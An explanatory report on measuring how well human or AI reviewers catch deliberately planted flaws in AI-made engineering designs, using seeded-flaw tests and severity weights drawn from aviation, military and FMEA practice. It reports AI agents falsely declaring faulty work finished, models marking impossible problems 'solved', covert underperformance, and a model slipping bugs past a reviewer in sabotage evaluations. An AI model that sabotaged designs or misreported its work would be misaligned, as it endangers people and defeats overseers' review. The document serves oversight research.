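# Severity-weighted catch rates for sabotage in engineering designs

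## Reviewing AI-made engineering designs for deliberate flaws

A severity-weighted catch rate measures how well a review finds flaws, giving more weight to flaws that would do more harm if missed. The measure matters when an AI system produces engineering designs and nobody can rule out that it deliberately put a flaw in one. Reviewers, whether people or other AI systems, then have to find the flaw before anyone builds from the design.

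The usual score for such a review is the plain catch rate (also called recall or the true-positive rate), which is the share of all flaws that the review finds. This measure counts a wrong sheet title and an undersized column as one flaw each, so a review that found nine wrong titles and missed the column would score 90%. Weighting flaws by severity corrects for this. A fuller evaluation also accounts for false alarms and the experts' time, and weighs the safety gained against the useful work delayed.

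### What a design package contains

A design usually reaches its reviewers as a package of documents. The requirements list what the design must do, such as the loads a bridge has to carry. Calculations show that the dimensions and materials meet those requirements. Computer models describe the geometry, and engineers often use them to simulate stress or flow. Drawings and specifications give the builder instructions.

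Regulators define the package in much the same way. For an aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) calls it the "type design", which consists of the drawings and specifications that fix the product's configuration, along with information on dimensions, materials and processes. CustomsMobile's *Issue of type certificate* reproduces the rule that an applicant for a certificate may also have to submit test reports and computations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) has a team of inspectors from several engineering disciplines verify that a plant's specifications, drawings, calculations and procedures correctly reflect its design bases.

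*CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems on bridge and tunnel drawings, reports that a set of civil engineering drawings runs to tens or hundreds of sheets and specifies every dimension down to single reinforcing bars. The median page in its collection contains 523 separate drawn items. The same beam or slab appears across plans, sections and schedules, and its values must agree in all of them. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) sorts review tasks by whether they require one sheet, several sheets of a set, or a comparison of the drawings with other documents.

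### What AI systems now do in design work

Language models can already improve a real component. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. The stent's computer-aided design (CAD) model had about 1,650 adjustable values, and GPT-6 Astra was allowed fifteen simulations. It proposed shapes, read the simulation results and tried again. It lowered the target measure of strain in the stent's bends by 32%, for $19 in model fees. An industrial optimiser with the same simulation limit achieved about a tenth of that reduction. A person still wrote the simulation set-up, because weaker models accept wrong set-ups and report success.

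ETN's Finnish trade report *AI-agentti vie suunnittelun RTL-tasolta valmiiksi piiriksi* describes Synopsys's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The agents take a chip's circuit from a description of its logic through to physical layout. Synopsys says more than 50 customer projects are under way.

Some test results look much weaker than this. In *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best agent completed 17.5% of 200 mechanical CAD tasks, against 87.0% for a human expert. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,301 tasks across 26 engineering programs. Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven models tested on a sample of them, scoring 44.7 out of 100. Stronger models have come out since. A good part of the shortfall also seems to come from operating the software. The *CADWorld* agents worked through screenshots and mouse actions, and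 all seven *EngiWorld* models did worse that way than with typed commands. On four problems that required passing files through a fixed chain of programs, all 28 runs failed. When the agents could choose their own route to the same engineering target, 13 of 28 runs succeeded.

Design remains harder for these systems than drafting. The best model in Zheng and colleagues' test scored above 90% at reading drawings and redrawing single pages, but 48% when it had to work out the changed values for a new sheet. In *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026), the four best models produced valid three-dimensional shapes about 99% of the time from plain-English descriptions of simple plates, boxes and brackets.

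Survey estimates of everyday AI use differ, probably because the surveys covered different questions and different people. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) reported that 27% of 1,000 professionals surveyed used AI in their operations. In Arup's *Architects and engineers relying daily on AI to design cities and infrastructure*, 36% of engineers, architects and city planners relied on it every day. In November 2026, the lawyers Gonzales, McDonald and McMullin (2026) wrote in *AI Risks Leave Construction Contracts, Coverage Misaligned* that AI was already doing substantive project work in design and construction. Chakraborty (2026) reported in *Octave advances AI workflows with engineering partners* that the contractors Fluor and MAIRE are also developing AI tools to check piping diagrams for compliance and to review 3D models.

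### Deliberate flaws and honest errors

Design sabotage is a flaw that the designer, human or machine, put in on purpose. An honest error can produce the same flaw with the same consequences, and it may be impossible to tell the two apart from the drawing.

AI agents make many honest errors. In one of Gao and colleagues' runs, an agent gave a mounting hole a role that did not match the source circuit board, then stated in its final report that the work met every requirement. Declaring faulty or incomplete work finished accounted for 87% of one leading model's failures and 74% of another's. Gao and colleagues attribute this to weak self-checking, and nothing they describe suggests that it was deliberate.

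Other cases are harder to classify. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave models mechanics problems that no real structure could satisfy, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load. Three recent models failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem, and still marked the original as "solved". This looks more like bad reporting than concealment, since anyone who reads the whole reply will see the flaw, but a pipeline that read only the status line would miss it.

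Researchers who study sabotage therefore have to define it. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human researcher play the saboteur in AI safety experiments and asked auditors to tell the sabotaged projects from the honest ones. They defined sabotage as any deliberate action that would lead the experiment to a wrong headline result. They did not count untidy work, mistakes that the researcher corrected in time, or small errors that did not change the conclusion.

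That definition counts a flaw only if it is consequential. For engineering designs, it seems better to count every deliberate flaw and weight each one by severity. Otherwise the score depends heavily on where someone drew the line between trivial and consequential flaws.

Few natural cases of sabotage are available to study. Shenoy and colleagues note that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covert underperformance. Evaluators testing whether a review would catch sabotage therefore have to insert the flaws themselves.

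### A seeded-flaw evaluation, step by step

A seeded flaw is a flaw that evaluators put in a test design to see whether reviewers find it. The evaluation starts with a set of designs, some flawed and some sound, and the evaluators know which are which.

The sound designs need as much care as the flawed ones. If a supposedly sound design contains a real mistake, a reviewer who spots it is recorded as raising a false alarm. To guard against this, Yang and Wang built their problems in pairs, one consistent and one with a single changed value or assumption, and had two independent methods solve each problem and agree to one part in a million. Mankodiya and colleagues started from real construction drawings, had experts insert small defects, and compared the sheets before and after to confirm that nothing else had changed. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), each scientific paper goes to review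 as one clean copy, used to measure false positives, and three copies with errors. Spreading the errors over three copies keeps each one closer to a typical paper, which would rarely contain a dozen such errors.

Reviewers then examine each design without knowing which group it belongs to and score how suspicious it looks, say from 0 to 100. The review flags every design that scores at or above a threshold and passes the rest. Flagged designs can go on to an audit, in which a qualified expert examines a single design closely. An audit costs more than the first review. The evaluators then compare the decisions with the answer key and count how many were correct and incorrect.

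Suppose 200 designs go in, 40 of them with one seeded flaw each and 160 sound. The first review might come out like this:

| | Flawed designs | Sound designs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 16 |
| Passed | 10 | 144 |

The catch rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The false-positive rate, the share of sound designs that the review flags as flawed, is 16 out of 160, or 10%. These two rates are the review's operating point at that threshold. A lower threshold flags more designs, so each rate rises or stays the same.

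Raising the catch rate can greatly increase false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors each gave a percentage belief that a project was sabotaged. With the threshold for flagging a project at 54%, the catch rate was 51% and the false-positive rate 31%. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised these rates to 82% and 73%. Across their 55 audits of sabotaged projects and 49 of honest ones, that meant roughly 17 more catches and 21 more false alarms. A catch rate is hard to interpret without its false-positive rate, because anyone can push it towards 100% by flagging nearly everything.

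The audit budget is the total expert time, or the number of audits, available for a batch of designs. In the example above, the review flagged 46 designs, 30 of them flawed. If the budget covers 20 audits and evaluators choose the designs at random from those flagged, the experts will see about 13 of the flawed ones. Even a perfect auditor would then confirm flaws in only about a third of the original 40. Holding back the other 26 flagged designs keeps the 75% catch rate but delays sound work, while releasing them gives up more than half the catches. Evaluators should state which stage their catch rate describes.

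A report of a catch rate should also state whether it is counting designs or flaws. The table counts designs, which is harmless when each flawed design has only one flaw. But Shenoy and colleagues' 12 sabotaged projects contained 33 acts of sabotage. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified one major act and the fifth partly identified it, but none identified the other two major acts. Counting designs would score that project as a success and leave out two serious misses that counting flaws would include. The share of flaws found, which is the strict meaning of catch rate, is the safer measure because repairing one flaw doesn't fix the others.

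### Where engineering strains the plain catch rate

Measures of this sort came into AI safety largely through tests of AI systems on software tasks. In Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), one model tried to slip bugs into a codebase while another reviewed the work. The first model could succeed only with consequential bugs that stayed in the code for a simulated two weeks, so severity was a yes-or-no condition. That simplification causes fairly few problems in software, because testers can run the code, often see a fault quickly, and repeat the test for almost nothing.

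Engineering designs are less forgiving, partly because the losses from flaws span many orders of magnitude. A callout that names the wrong detail may only mean some phone calls for a contractor, while one of Yang and Wang's impossible problems describes a turbine disk spinning faster than its bursting speed. For illustration, if the callout costs a few hundred dollars to sort out and a structural collapse costs a few hundred million, the ratio is about a million to one. With anything like that spread, the plain catch rate mostly reflects the most common flaws, which tend to cause small losses.

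Time is another difficulty. A drawing set stays with a structure from design through construction to long-term maintenance, as Zheng and colleagues describe, and engineers who repair an old structure often have only the record drawings. A flaw in how a joint sheds water, or in how a weld stands up to repeated loading, may take years to show, so a firm whose reviewers recently passed one can still have a clean record. Evaluators therefore can't learn the current catch rate from experience in service, and they have to estimate the loss from a missed flaw in advance.

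Close review also takes time. Shenoy and colleagues allowed 90 minutes of active work per audit, which was not enough. An audit of a sabotaged project produced a higher suspicion score than an audit of an honest one 51% of the time after half an hour and 59% of the time at the end. Guessing would give 50%, and the improvement was uncertain. Checking a physical design can take far longer. Starostina and colleagues' independent simulation of a single stent needed 17 to 39 hours of computing time per run. An auditor who has to rebuild a calculation, wait for such a run and interpret it could easily spend days on one design. Each false alarm that reaches audit uses up some of the auditors' time, which the plain catch rate does not measure.

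A literature search, repeated in December 2026, found no established severity-weighted metric for design sabotage, though some existing measures are similar in name or form. Shenoy and colleagues label each act of sabotage major or minor, but their overall identification score gives all 33 equal weight. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* grades its planted errors by "severity", but this means how blatant an error is, which is nearly separate from how much damage it would do. In *Metrics and Methodology for Hardware Security Constructs*, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues count the weaknesses in computer hardware that an attack can exploit, but don't estimate the resulting loss. Zheng and colleagues weight the parts of their score according to whether an engineer can edit the resulting file. The largest penalties are therefore for faults that move lines to the wrong layer and leave the printed sheet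 unchanged. A wrong digit in a dimension, which a builder might follow, lowers the score less.

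## How severe a design flaw is

A severity-weighted catch rate requires a severity estimate for each flaw. For decades, safety engineers in aviation and defence have sorted failures into a few classes according to the harm they could do. Although engineers designed these scales for accidents rather than sabotage, the scales provide much of what is needed to estimate a flaw's severity.

### Classes of consequence

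The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the aviation scale in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B. The circular covers aircraft systems such as flight controls and leaves airframe strength largely to other rules. It grades "failure conditions", the effects that failures or errors have on the aircraft and on people in or near it. More severe effects have to be rarer.

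| Class | Typical effect | Allowable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, distress, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
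| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

Engineers calculate the average by dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours flown. At the limit, a given catastrophic condition would occur about once in a billion flight hours. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe.

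The US military scale comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. The scale has four categories, and a possible accident belongs in a category if it could cause any one of the harms listed for that category.

| Category | Injury or illness | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
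| Marginal | At least one lost work day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost work day | Under $100,000 |

Environmental damage has its own thresholds. The monetary figure is the total cost of repairs, replacement, clean-up, injuries, liabilities and fines. These criteria make the military scale easier to apply to a bridge or a pump, which has no flight crew.

The two scales don't always agree. The FAA rates a failure that kills one passenger as hazardous, while the Department of Defense rates it as catastrophic. The boundaries also change over time. Gill (2012) notes in slides titled *MIL-STD-882E* that the 2012 revision raised the dollar thresholds to match the cost of current programmes. The catastrophic category had previously started at $1 million, so the same $2 million loss went from catastrophic to critical.

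The bigger problem for a weighted catch rate is that the top class has no upper limit. A $10 million loss and a $10 billion loss are both classed as catastrophic, as are two deaths and two hundred. Since flaws in that class will usually account for most of the total weight, evaluators should record an estimated loss alongside the class. They should also state which edition of which scale they used.

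### What carries over to deliberate flaws

The FAA requires applicants to consider "external events", such as gusts, lightning, bird strikes and baggage fires, but its definition of the term excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. The Department of Defense likewise defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional harm.

The severity classes still apply to sabotage. A control surface that jams in flight has the same effect on the aircraft whether the cause was a worn bearing or a falsified dimension.

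The failure probabilities do not carry over to sabotage. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of those to the design of aircraft systems, which gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes combined. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, so each condition's share was 10⁻⁹. Such a figure makes sense for parts that wear out or break at rates engineers can estimate, and the FAA reserves its numbers for hazards that are "statistically controllable". A decision to falsify a drawing has no rate per flight hour, and the resulting flaw is in every aircraft that follows the drawing.

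The FAA does not count even honest design mistakes as failures. For complex systems, it accepts a programme of planned checks on the requirements, design and implementation. The more severe a malfunction could be, the more rigorous these checks must be. Engineers can therefore use a severity class to decide how thoroughly to check for design errors without estimating how often designers make them.

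*AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers intentional electronic interference with aircraft systems. It keeps the safety classes but combines them with the difficulty of the attack instead of the probability of failure used in ordinary safety analysis. This approach only partly fits design sabotage, because a designer who already controls the drawings does not need to break in.

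The probability that a flaw already in the design will lead to a failure is still useful. It depends on loads, materials and use, and engineers can often estimate it without knowing why the flaw is there.

### Severity as an expected loss

The severity of a flaw is the loss to expect if the flaw passes the review being measured. It is the product of three factors:

severity = chance that later stages miss the flaw × chance that it then causes a failure in service × loss from that failure

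Later stages include prototype tests, factory and site inspections, and checks before the product enters service. An audit of only flagged designs does not count as a later stage here, because unflagged designs never reach it.

Take two flaws that could each cause a loss of 1,000, in whatever unit the evaluators have chosen:

| | Flaw X | Flaw Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that later tests miss it | 20% | 1% |
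| Chance of failure in service | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Loss from the failure | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Severity | 10 | 5 |

Flaw Y is ten times as likely as flaw X to cause a failure if it reaches service, but X is twice as severe because later tests are much less likely to catch it. Both flaws would fall in the same class on the FAA or military scale, because those scales classify a flaw only by the loss it could cause.

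This ranking depends heavily on the share of flaws that later tests are assumed to miss. If they actually miss 3% of flaws like Y, Y's severity is 15 and it ranks above X. Without later tests, X scores 50 and Y scores 500.

Boeing in effect counted on a later catch when it graded a hazard on the 737 MAX. The hazard was unintended activation of MCAS, an automatic function that could push the aircraft's nose down. After two crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined the hazard assessments. It reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and respond to an unintended activation in a certain way, and that the accident crews responded differently. A separate factor for later stages lets anyone see such an assumption and recalculate without it. The FAA now asks applicants who rely on crew action to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all.

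An average miss rate can mislead too. Later tests may catch 99% of flaws of a certain type, but if the tests and the review both rely on the same computer model, an error in that model can get past both. Evaluators should therefore estimate the miss rate for the particular flaw they seeded where they can. They could put the flaw directly into the later tests and see what happens. (A saboteur who knows the tests might also pick a flaw that they miss, which "When the designer chooses the flaw" takes up.)

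When a flaw has several possible outcomes, its severity is the sum of their expected losses. Suppose a flaw that gets past the later tests has a 10% chance of causing a leak, with a loss of 20, and a 0.1% chance of causing a collapse, with a loss of 10,000. The leak adds 2 to the severity and the collapse adds 10, so the collapse accounts for most of it even though it is a hundred times less likely.

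The loss should also cover every copy of the design. If a manufacturer builds 100 units with flaw X and each can fail separately, the severity is 1,000, assuming the tests would catch the flaw in all of them or in none. Conventional scoring tends to leave out the number of copies. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product or process could go wrong and scores each for severity, occurrence and detectability. Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, point out that none of those scores reflects how many patients an error would reach before someone noticed it. They suggest a fourth factor for this, which can go into the loss in the formula above.

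The formula leaves out the cost of repairing flaws that later tests catch. That cost is often small compared with the cost of an accident, but it can matter. If a late repair costs 20, including it brings flaw X to 26 and flaw Y to about 25, which nearly removes the difference between them.

### Leaving out the review being measured

Severity describes what happens after the review has missed a flaw, so the formula includes the chance that later stages will catch the flaw but not the chance that the review will. The catch rate already measures the review's chance, and including it in the severity would count it twice.

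Suppose two flaws each have a severity of 100, and a review catches the obvious one 90% of the time and the subtle one 30% of the time. Its expected severity-weighted catch rate is (90 + 30) / 200, or 60%. If the evaluators instead scale each severity by the review's chance of missing the flaw, the weights become 10 and 70, and the score becomes (9 + 21) / 80, or 37.5%. If the review then improves and catches the obvious flaw every time, that flaw's weight falls to zero and the score drops to 30%, even though the review is better. With the original severities as weights, the same improvement raises the score from 60% to 65%.

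FMEA teams traditionally multiply severity, occurrence and detectability to get a single "risk priority number". *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) objects that better detection can greatly reduce this number while the hazard itself stays the same.

Rangel and colleagues show how to avoid the problem. Nine medical physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 ways radiotherapy could go wrong. To find out what an extra check on each patient's treatment plan was worth, they scored detectability as if the standard checks were in place and the extra one was not.

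Such an instruction may not be enough. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues (2021) asked staff at two radiotherapy centres to ignore existing quality checks when ranking hazards. A corrupted calculation spreadsheet ranked first at one centre and fifteenth at the other, which double-checked its manual calculations and measured the dose in every patient. The second centre's detectability score was almost three times lower, meaning that staff there thought the error was easier to catch. Existing checks may have influenced the scores despite the instruction. For seeded flaws, the simplest protection is to set every severity rating before the review starts and keep the reviewers' results from the graders.

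### Flaws that are dangerous together

Some flaws do nothing until something else goes wrong. A backup pump that cannot start has no effect while the main pump runs, so an engineer who looked only at normal operation might grade the fault as minor. The FAA calls a failure "latent" if nobody detects it when it happens, and "significant" if it could combine with another failure or event to produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition.

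The FAA's arithmetic for latent failures shows how much a deliberate flaw can raise the risk of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires both a latent failure of the backup and a failure of the main system, designers might allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup has already failed and a main-system failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. The product is the required limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A design flaw that stops the backup from ever working raises the first figure to 1 and the combined rate to 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the limit. The severity of the backup flaw should therefore include the chance that the main system will fail at some point during the product's life.

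Two flaws in the same design can also make each other worse. The FAA warns that conditions graded minor or major individually may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. This could easily happen in tests of sabotage, since the sabotaged projects in Shenoy and colleagues' study averaged nearly three acts of sabotage each.

Suppose flaws A and B each have a severity of 1 alone and 500 together. It seems better to enter the pair as a single item with a severity of 500, because listing the flaws separately at 1 each badly understates the danger, and listing each at 500 counts the same loss twice. If the review finds either flaw and someone repairs it, the expected loss falls to 1, so the review earns credit for 499 of the 500. The other flaw still needs repair, and evaluators should record it as missed with a severity of 1.

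Evaluators who seeded the flaws know what to compare, but finding the dangerous pairs still takes some work. Ten flaws in one package make 45 pairs, which an engineer could check one by one. Larger combinations soon become too many to check, so the engineer would have to concentrate on flaws that affect the same function or its backup.

Evaluators also shouldn't assume that the flaws in a pair are independent. If each appeared independently in 1% of designs, both would appear in 1 design in 10,000, but a designer who planted both would make the pair far more common. The FAA applies the same caution to hardware, counting any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

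### Lost safety margin

A flaw may weaken a part without breaking it. Suppose a steel hanger should be able to carry three times its expected load, and a flaw reduces that to 1.3 times. The hanger still holds in ordinary use and might hold for the life of the building.

The FAA classes count a loss of safety margin as a harm even if nobody gets hurt. A slight reduction is minor, a significant one is major and a large one is hazardous. The hanger could reasonably count as hazardous on that scale.

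An expected-loss calculation may give a much lower severity. Suppose the flaw raises the chance of failure over the building's life from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, later inspections miss it half the time, and a failure would cause a loss of 1,000. Only the increase in risk counts, because even the sound design has a small chance of failure. The severity is 0.5 × (0.001 − 0.00001) × 1,000, or about 0.5, which is a twentieth of the severity of flaw X.

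The calculated figure is probably too low because its failure chance is based only on known loads. Engineers include safety margins partly to cover conditions they cannot define or foresee, as the FAA notes in its list of fail-safe design principles. Evaluators could treat the 0.5 as a lower bound, record the class beside it, and check whether a failure chance ten times higher would change their conclusions about the review.

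### When experts disagree

Most of these estimates depend on judgement. The FAA calls the classification of failure conditions "necessarily qualitative", and qualified people can assign the same flaw to different classes.

Published figures on disagreement vary widely, and most come from outside engineering design. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Rangel and colleagues' study of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, individual scores for 17 of 34 failure modes differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. That count includes differences over occurrence and detectability as well as severity. The team found it easier to agree on severity and occurrence than on detectability, and their scores moved closer together after they rewrote vague failure modes as concrete scenarios.

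In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a less encouraging study from mental health, three experts rated AI-written replies for the severity of potential harm. The reliability of a single expert's rating was 0.186, meaning that real differences between the replies accounted for only about 19% of the variation in scores. Averaging the three experts' ratings raised the reliability to 0.406. The experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes replies, and their disagreement was systematic because they had different views on what an AI system should do. Engineers would probably agree more often, because they share building codes and physics. Still, disagreement about the most serious flaws would do the most damage to a severity-weighted score.

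It may help to ask experts about the factors that determine a severity grade rather than for the grade itself. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for AI agents, eight people answered specific questions about each threat, and the researchers derived severity bands from their answers. Any two raters' answers led to the same band about 92% of the time. This figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, and could be high partly because many threats fell into the same band. The method would still suit design flaws. Evaluators could ask experts what would break, how many people would be nearby and what the repairs would cost, then work out the severity class from the answers.

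When experts still disagree, the result can depend heavily on how evaluators combine the scores. Rangel and colleagues tried three methods, each time using a priority table from the car industry to identify which of the 63 failure modes needed action. They identified 8 using average scores, 38 using the highest score anyone gave on each factor, and 7 using the lowest occurrence score, the highest severity score and the average detectability score.

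Averaging can also hide the reason for a disagreement. If one engineer calls a flaw minor and another calls it catastrophic, they may be imagining different failures, and the average would fit neither. Rangel and colleagues discussed every item with widely spread scores, then let each physicist revise or keep their score. Evaluators of a design review could do the same, then calculate the catch rate separately with each expert's severities, since a single averaged score can conceal large differences. Suppose one expert gives flaw P a severity of 100 and flaw Q a severity of 10, and another expert gives the reverse. A review that catches only P scores 91% with the first expert's severities and 9% with the second's.

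Experts can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared a hospital team's scores for errors with two antibiotics against the hospital's incident records. There was no significant correlation, and the team's severity and probability scores were much higher than the records suggested. The teams in the study also left out missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The mismatch doesn't prove that the team overestimated the danger, because staff don't report every incident and a rare disaster may never appear in the records. Engineers can sometimes get better evidence than either source provides by loading a flawed part until it breaks, which would at least test the failure chance behind a severity estimate.

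## Turning severity into weights

With a severity for every seeded flaw, evaluators can turn the results of a review into a single score. They give each flaw *i* a severity weight, wᵢ, and record the outcome as cᵢ, which is 1 if the review caught the flaw and 0 if it did not. Then

severity-weighted catch rate = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A review that catches flaws with weights of 100 and 5 but misses one with a weight of 20 scores 105/125, or 84%. With equal weights the formula gives the plain catch rate, here 67%. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the score unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter.

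The natural weight for a flaw is its severity. If engineers repair whatever the review catches, a score of 84% then means that the review removed 84% of the expected loss from the seeded flaws. But evaluators often have only a severity class for each flaw, so they have to decide how much more a catastrophic flaw should count than a minor one.

### Credit for an incomplete diagnosis

Reviewers sometimes notice that something is wrong without working out what. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors, for instance, partly identified some acts of sabotage. One option is to give no credit for partial identification. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tested tools that scan software for security weaknesses, and counted a weakness as found only if the tool named the right file, an acceptable type of weakness and a location within ten lines of the correct one.

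In the formula, cᵢ can also be a fraction. A reasonable choice is the share of the flaw's expected loss that engineers would remove because of the reviewer's comment. In the earlier example of a flaw with a severity of 12, a possible leak accounted for 2 and a possible collapse for 10. If a reviewer notices only the leak, and the comment leads to a repair that prevents only the leak, the credit is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the comment just tells engineers to check a certain joint, and engineers who follow such comments find and repair the flaw 60% of the time, the credit is 0.6.

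Measuring that 60% would be expensive, because it would require giving the comments to engineers who have not seen the answer key. Evaluators could instead give every incomplete diagnosis half credit and publish the all-or-nothing score beside it. A reviewer who flags the right drawing for a wrong reason should probably get no credit for the flaw, because an engineer who looks into the stated reason may dismiss it and release the design.

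### Two reviewers, five sets of weights

The choice of weights can determine which of two reviewers scores higher. In this invented example, both reviewers examine the same 100 seeded flaws, which the evaluators have sorted into four of the aviation classes.

| Class | Flaws | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 60 | 54 (90%) | 30 (50%) |
| Major | 25 | 20 (80%) | 15 (60%) |
| Hazardous | 12 | 6 (50%) | 10 (83%) |
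| Catastrophic | 3 | 0 (0%) | 3 (100%) |

Reviewer A is thorough about small things and misses every flaw that could destroy the product. Reviewer B lets half the minor flaws through and finds nearly all the dangerous ones. Their scores under five sets of weights are:

| Scheme | Weights, from minor to catastrophic | A | B | Share of total weight in the three catastrophic flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
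| Unweighted | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 80% | 58% | 3% |
| Class numbers | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 71% | 65% | 8% |
| Demerits | 1, 10, 50, 100 | 46% | 81% | 25% |
| Tenfold steps | 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 19% | 93% | 67% |
| Hundredfold steps | 1, 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 | 2% | 99% | 96% |

In the demerit row, for example, the flaws have a total weight of 60 × 1 + 25 × 10 + 12 × 50 + 3 × 100 = 1,210. Reviewer A's catches weigh 54 + 200 + 300 + 0 = 554, which is 46% of the total.

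A leads under the first two schemes and B under the other three. If each class counts a fixed number of times as much as the class below, B overtakes A when that number rises above about 1.86. Anyone who thinks each class is at least twice as serious as the one below should therefore prefer B, and doesn't need to decide whether the right number is ten or a hundred.

The size of the scores is much less stable than the ranking. A's results are worth anything from 80% to 2%, so a weighted catch rate means little unless the weights come with it. Steep weights also make the score depend on very few flaws. With hundredfold steps, B would fall from 99% to 67% by missing one catastrophic flaw, and half credit for one such flaw would lift A from 2% to 18%. ("What reviewers catch, by severity" works out how uncertain a result based on three flaws is.)

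### Ranks and quantities

The weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 are only the class numbers. They put the classes in order but don't measure how much worse one class is than another. If the evaluators numbered the same classes from 0 to 3, A would score 55% and B 76%, and their ranking would reverse.

Engineers have argued for years about this mistake in FMEA's risk priority number (RPN), in which each of the three scores is a rank from 1 to 10. Bowles, in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), calls the method seriously flawed, mainly because it treats ranks as quantities. On one traditional occurrence scale, a rank of 4 means that about 1 item in 2,000 fails and a rank of 8 means about 1 in 8. Moving from 4 to 8 doubles the RPN, although the failure becomes 250 times as likely.

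Bowles's other objections follow from the multiplication. The RPN scale has gaps, since no three ranks multiply to a number between 900 and 1,000, for example. The RPN is also more sensitive to a change in one rank when the other two are high. Raising the occurrence rank by one adds 100 if the other two ranks are both 10, and 1 if they are both 1.

Very different failures can also share an RPN. Quality Digest (2020) gives the example of two failures that both occur often. One can kill a customer but is usually found before shipment (ranks of 10, 8 and 3), and the other is a minor annoyance that almost always reaches the customer (3, 8 and 10). Both have an RPN of 240. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) counts 1,000 possible combinations of ranks but only 120 possible products, with as many as 24 combinations giving the same product.

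Wheeler attributes the error to the type of scale. Ranks give only an order, but addition needs equal distances between neighbouring values, and multiplication and division also need a true zero. Fahrenheit temperatures have equal distances but no true zero, so it makes sense to add ten degrees but not to call 60° "three-quarters of" 80°. A weighted catch rate divides one sum of weights by another, so its weights need a scale with equal distances and a true zero, on which a weight of 50 means fifty times as serious as a weight of 1.

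The severity formula in "How severe a design flaw is" also multiplies three numbers, but two are probabilities and the third is a loss. A 20% chance is twice a 10% chance, so the product, unlike an RPN, is meaningful if the estimates are right, though they may be poor.

Defenders of the RPN have some reasonable replies. Quality Digest notes that the older method already required teams to deal with any failure ranked 9 or 10 for severity, whatever its RPN. That protects against the worst mix-ups but leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. Some of Wheeler's readers replied that teams gain more from describing failures carefully than from arguing over the scoring. One warned against looking at severity alone, because a site could put all its effort into work at 1,000 feet, which it already controls well, while work at 10 feet causes 60 incidents a month.

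Wheeler's replacement is a three-digit code. The team ranks each aspect from 1 to 5, writes severity first, then occurrence, then detection, and sorts the codes as ordinary numbers. This uses only the order of the ranks, but it means any difference in severity outweighs any difference in occurrence or detection. A reader asked whether, on a longer scale, 811 should come before 799 when the 799 failure is only slightly less severe but far more frequent and far harder to detect. Ranking reviewers by their catastrophic catches, and using the other classes only to break ties, would create the same problem. B would sensibly beat A, but a reviewer who caught only the three catastrophic flaws would also beat one who caught two of them and all 97 other flaws.

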